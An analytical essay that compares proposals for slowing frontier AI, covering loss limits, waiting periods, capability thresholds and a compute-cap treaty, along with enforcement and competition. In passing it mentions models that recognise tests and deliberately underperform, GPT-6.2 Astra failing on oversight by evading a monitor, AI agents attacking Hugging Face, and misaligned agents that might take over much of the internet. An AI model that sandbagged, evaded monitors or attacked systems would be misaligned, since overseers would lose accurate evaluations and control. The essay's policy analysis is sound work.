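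Pachocki doesn't say exactly where the first limit should be. If it were 0.70, OpenAI could reach it in early 2027 at its recent pace, so developers would have only a few months to agree. The limit would then hold until they reached the milestone, and a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring could take one year or ten. A company under commercial pressure may be tempted to settle for an easier milestone.

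A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, was a step backward by that standard.

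Altman and Brockman also propose a limit on how far AI should surpass people, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody understood what it was doing. Progress on alignment alone would not be enough to lift the limit, which they would relax as confidence in safety grows and as people themselves become more capable. Altman expects monitoring and alignment to be the binding constraints at first, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

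### Waiting before building a successor

Amodei's waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. For 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable new model for safety research but not to improve its successors. Anthropic is already trying this with a 14-day wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the total delay from waiting 14 days with each new generation of models. He assumes that Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations, so the waits would add up to 84 days, or less than three months. The same calculation for Amodei's proposed law gives 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he hopes for.

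Häggström's figure assumes that no progress happens during the wait, as he points out. In practice, the company would carry on with its previous model. If the new model would have made research s times as fast as the old one does, then a wait of W days delays progress by only:

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

The table applies this to six generations.

| Wait per generation | All capability research stops | New model would make research 1.2 times as fast | New model would make research twice as fast |
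|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 14 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 60 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 90 days | 270 days |

Even with 90-day waits, the total delay would reach a year only if each model made research about three times as fast as its predecessor did. The rule usefully delays progress more when AI is speeding up research more. It also gives people time to examine each model before it helps build the next, which may be worth more than the delay itself.

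The waiting period doesn't restrict training or inference compute. During the wait, a company could give its older model a larger token budget and recover some of the lost research ability. It could also train several slightly better models instead of one much better one, so that none triggered the rule. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating in RL may also make the RL more productive.

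### Thresholds for capability

According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A regulator could block a model that exceeded a set level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. In principle, such thresholds cover every route to greater capability, including better algorithms and RL.

The result depends on how many tokens the testers allow. If the threshold were an 80% time horizon of 8 hours, the best models in AISI's hacking tests would pass with 2.5 million tokens and fail with 50 million. The law would have to specify a token budget and raise it over time. A dangerous model might also pass by recognising the test and deliberately underperforming.

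A capability threshold is also harder to apply before training than a limit on loss, because nobody can reliably predict which new abilities a larger model will have. The regulator might find out that a model exceeds the threshold only after it has been trained. Amodei's proposal partly deals with this by requiring companies to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, not just when they release it. But the essay leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency.

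### Limits on training compute

The MIRI team's treaty would require developers to declare any training run above 10^22 FLOP, get approval for it and accept oversight. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Of two models from 2022, Chinchilla's training run would be legal with approval, and Google's PaLM's would be banned. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training completely.

Its main advantage is that inspectors can check it from outside the companies by tracking chips. With chips that can do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1,000 chips for a month, which is hard to hide if governments track who buys them. A training run of 10^22 FLOP would take only ten, so the lower threshold would be much harder to enforce.

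Extra inference compute would partly offset the treaty's limit on training compute. Ord has worried that it could make a 10^24 FLOP model perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that replacing a factor of ten in training compute takes 14 to 25 times more inference tokens, so replacing the factor of 1,000 in Ord's example would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times more. Scores in the data level off long before that. The treaty would therefore still restrict the best systems, although on many tasks extra inference could realistically match a tenfold increase in training compute.

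RL is another way around the limit. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models match ordinary models trained with ten times more compute. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to control such gains but may be too high. At the ratio DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, RL after a 10^24 FLOP run would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the post-training limit.

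Synthetic data is even harder to control. Suppose a developer had 600,000 model-written solutions, as DeepSeek did for R1, and each was 10,000 tokens long. Training a model with 10^11 parameters on them once would take 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the threshold for declaring a run. A developer could use a lot of inference compute to produce excellent solutions and then train on them without breaking the limit, unless the rules counted the compute used to write them. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence that companies do this repeatedly, but notes that the falling cost of inference makes it easier.

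Better algorithms would weaken the limit further. If they improved 3.5-fold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve after 22 months what had previously taken 10^25. They would probably improve more slowly under the treaty, because much of the progress comes from experiments that use large amounts of compute. But the authorities would still have to lower the limit from time to time, and each reduction would bring more small clusters under the rules.

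### Checking from the inside

The limit on training compute can be checked mainly by counting chips, but checking the other limits requires seeing what happens inside the companies. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank regulators work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed.

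Evaluators with that access could run a secret loss test on a new model or check whether staff were using it for capability research during a waiting period. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that the access has turned out narrower than the companies promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence in METR's study of the company, so everyone else, including competitors who might agree to the same limits, has to trust METR's judgement.

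Mowshowitz also doubts that required tests and risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get around them, unless someone had the power to act on the results. Amodei's proposed law would give regulators that power, including over training and internal use. OpenAI's statement doesn't say who would enforce its limits or what role governments would have.

### Would rivals follow?

A company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Hindustan Times asks whether rivals and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit on loss. A developer that had already released a model's parameters could not stop others from training the model further.

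Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Those margins leave room for a six-week delay but not for an extra year or two. To gain that much time without losing the lead, the United States would have to bring China into an agreement or slow it down by other means. Amodei wants to try both, through safety talks and tighter export controls on AI chips. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, because China may be better at following the frontier than at advancing it.

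Häggström rejects the premise that a company should wait for its rivals to stop. If a company is on course to destroy the world, he argues, it should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. He supports SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Stopping alone makes sense if the company's own models are the main danger. If rivals would build the same models a few months later, it delays the danger by only those months, apart from any effect the example has on governments and other companies. Amodei also relies on setting an example, but with much smaller steps, and thinks this works best for a company that stays in the lead.

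Some politicians would take the decision away from the companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei opposes a ban or a full pause because authoritarian states might build such systems first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no good reason for this last belief, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined.

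### What a slowdown would cost

Some people don't accept that progress needs to slow. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's first essay, and that Washington called the plan a hoax. Amodei knows that delay can also do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people could die because of a one-year delay.

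Most businesses would lose little from a slower year of AI progress. The National argues that they have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. In a survey for Stanford's 2026 AI Index, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but in nearly every part, fewer than 10% used AI agents. Companies could spend the slower year redesigning their work around existing models. The argument applies less to medical research or mathematics, where the newest models sometimes do things that earlier ones could not.

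Others think alignment research already has enough time, and it may have years to catch up if AI performance on real jobs is improving as slowly as Naam believes. But the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents shows that AI can cause harm before it is good at ordinary work. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this, so his dates deserve little weight.

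Long timelines are also a weaker objection to some limits than to others. A limit on loss at 0.70 would not constrain OpenAI until it had a model near that level, which could take until 2028 at its older pace. Such a limit hardly matters unless progress is fast, which is when people most need it. The MIRI team's treaty would take effect immediately however fast progress is, so supporting it requires much more confidence that the danger is close or that nobody can recognise it in time.

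Researchers also need capable models to study, which Amodei used to consider a good reason not to slow down. He writes that pausing in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. He thinks today's models provide plenty to study. The failures in GPT-6.2 Astra support his view, since a model has to be quite capable before it can recognise a test or evade a monitor. Researchers could learn a lot from a pause that let them keep using existing models, though they might miss failures that appear only in stronger ones.

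### Who sets the pace

Outsiders have reason to be suspicious when the leading companies ask for a slowdown. Siegler lists the cynical explanations: the companies want to keep out competitors, cut their spending before going public, or hide a shortage of compute. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. He agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but thinks governments should change the companies' incentives instead of letting the industry police itself.

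Amodei now says much the same about self-regulation, and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's record is less consistent. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill from October would have overridden state laws, and that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thinks the company is lobbying for minimal oversight.

The motives matter less if the rules are specific enough for others to enforce. Of the four proposals, only the MIRI team's states its main limits as numbers a company could check its next training run against. Pachocki hasn't set the first limit on loss or said how good a new monitoring method would have to be, and Amodei leaves an agency to set his capability thresholds. OpenAI may be a few months from a loss of 0.70, and Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to start its next pretraining run, so both companies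 may pass the points where such limits would first apply before anyone has agreed on them.
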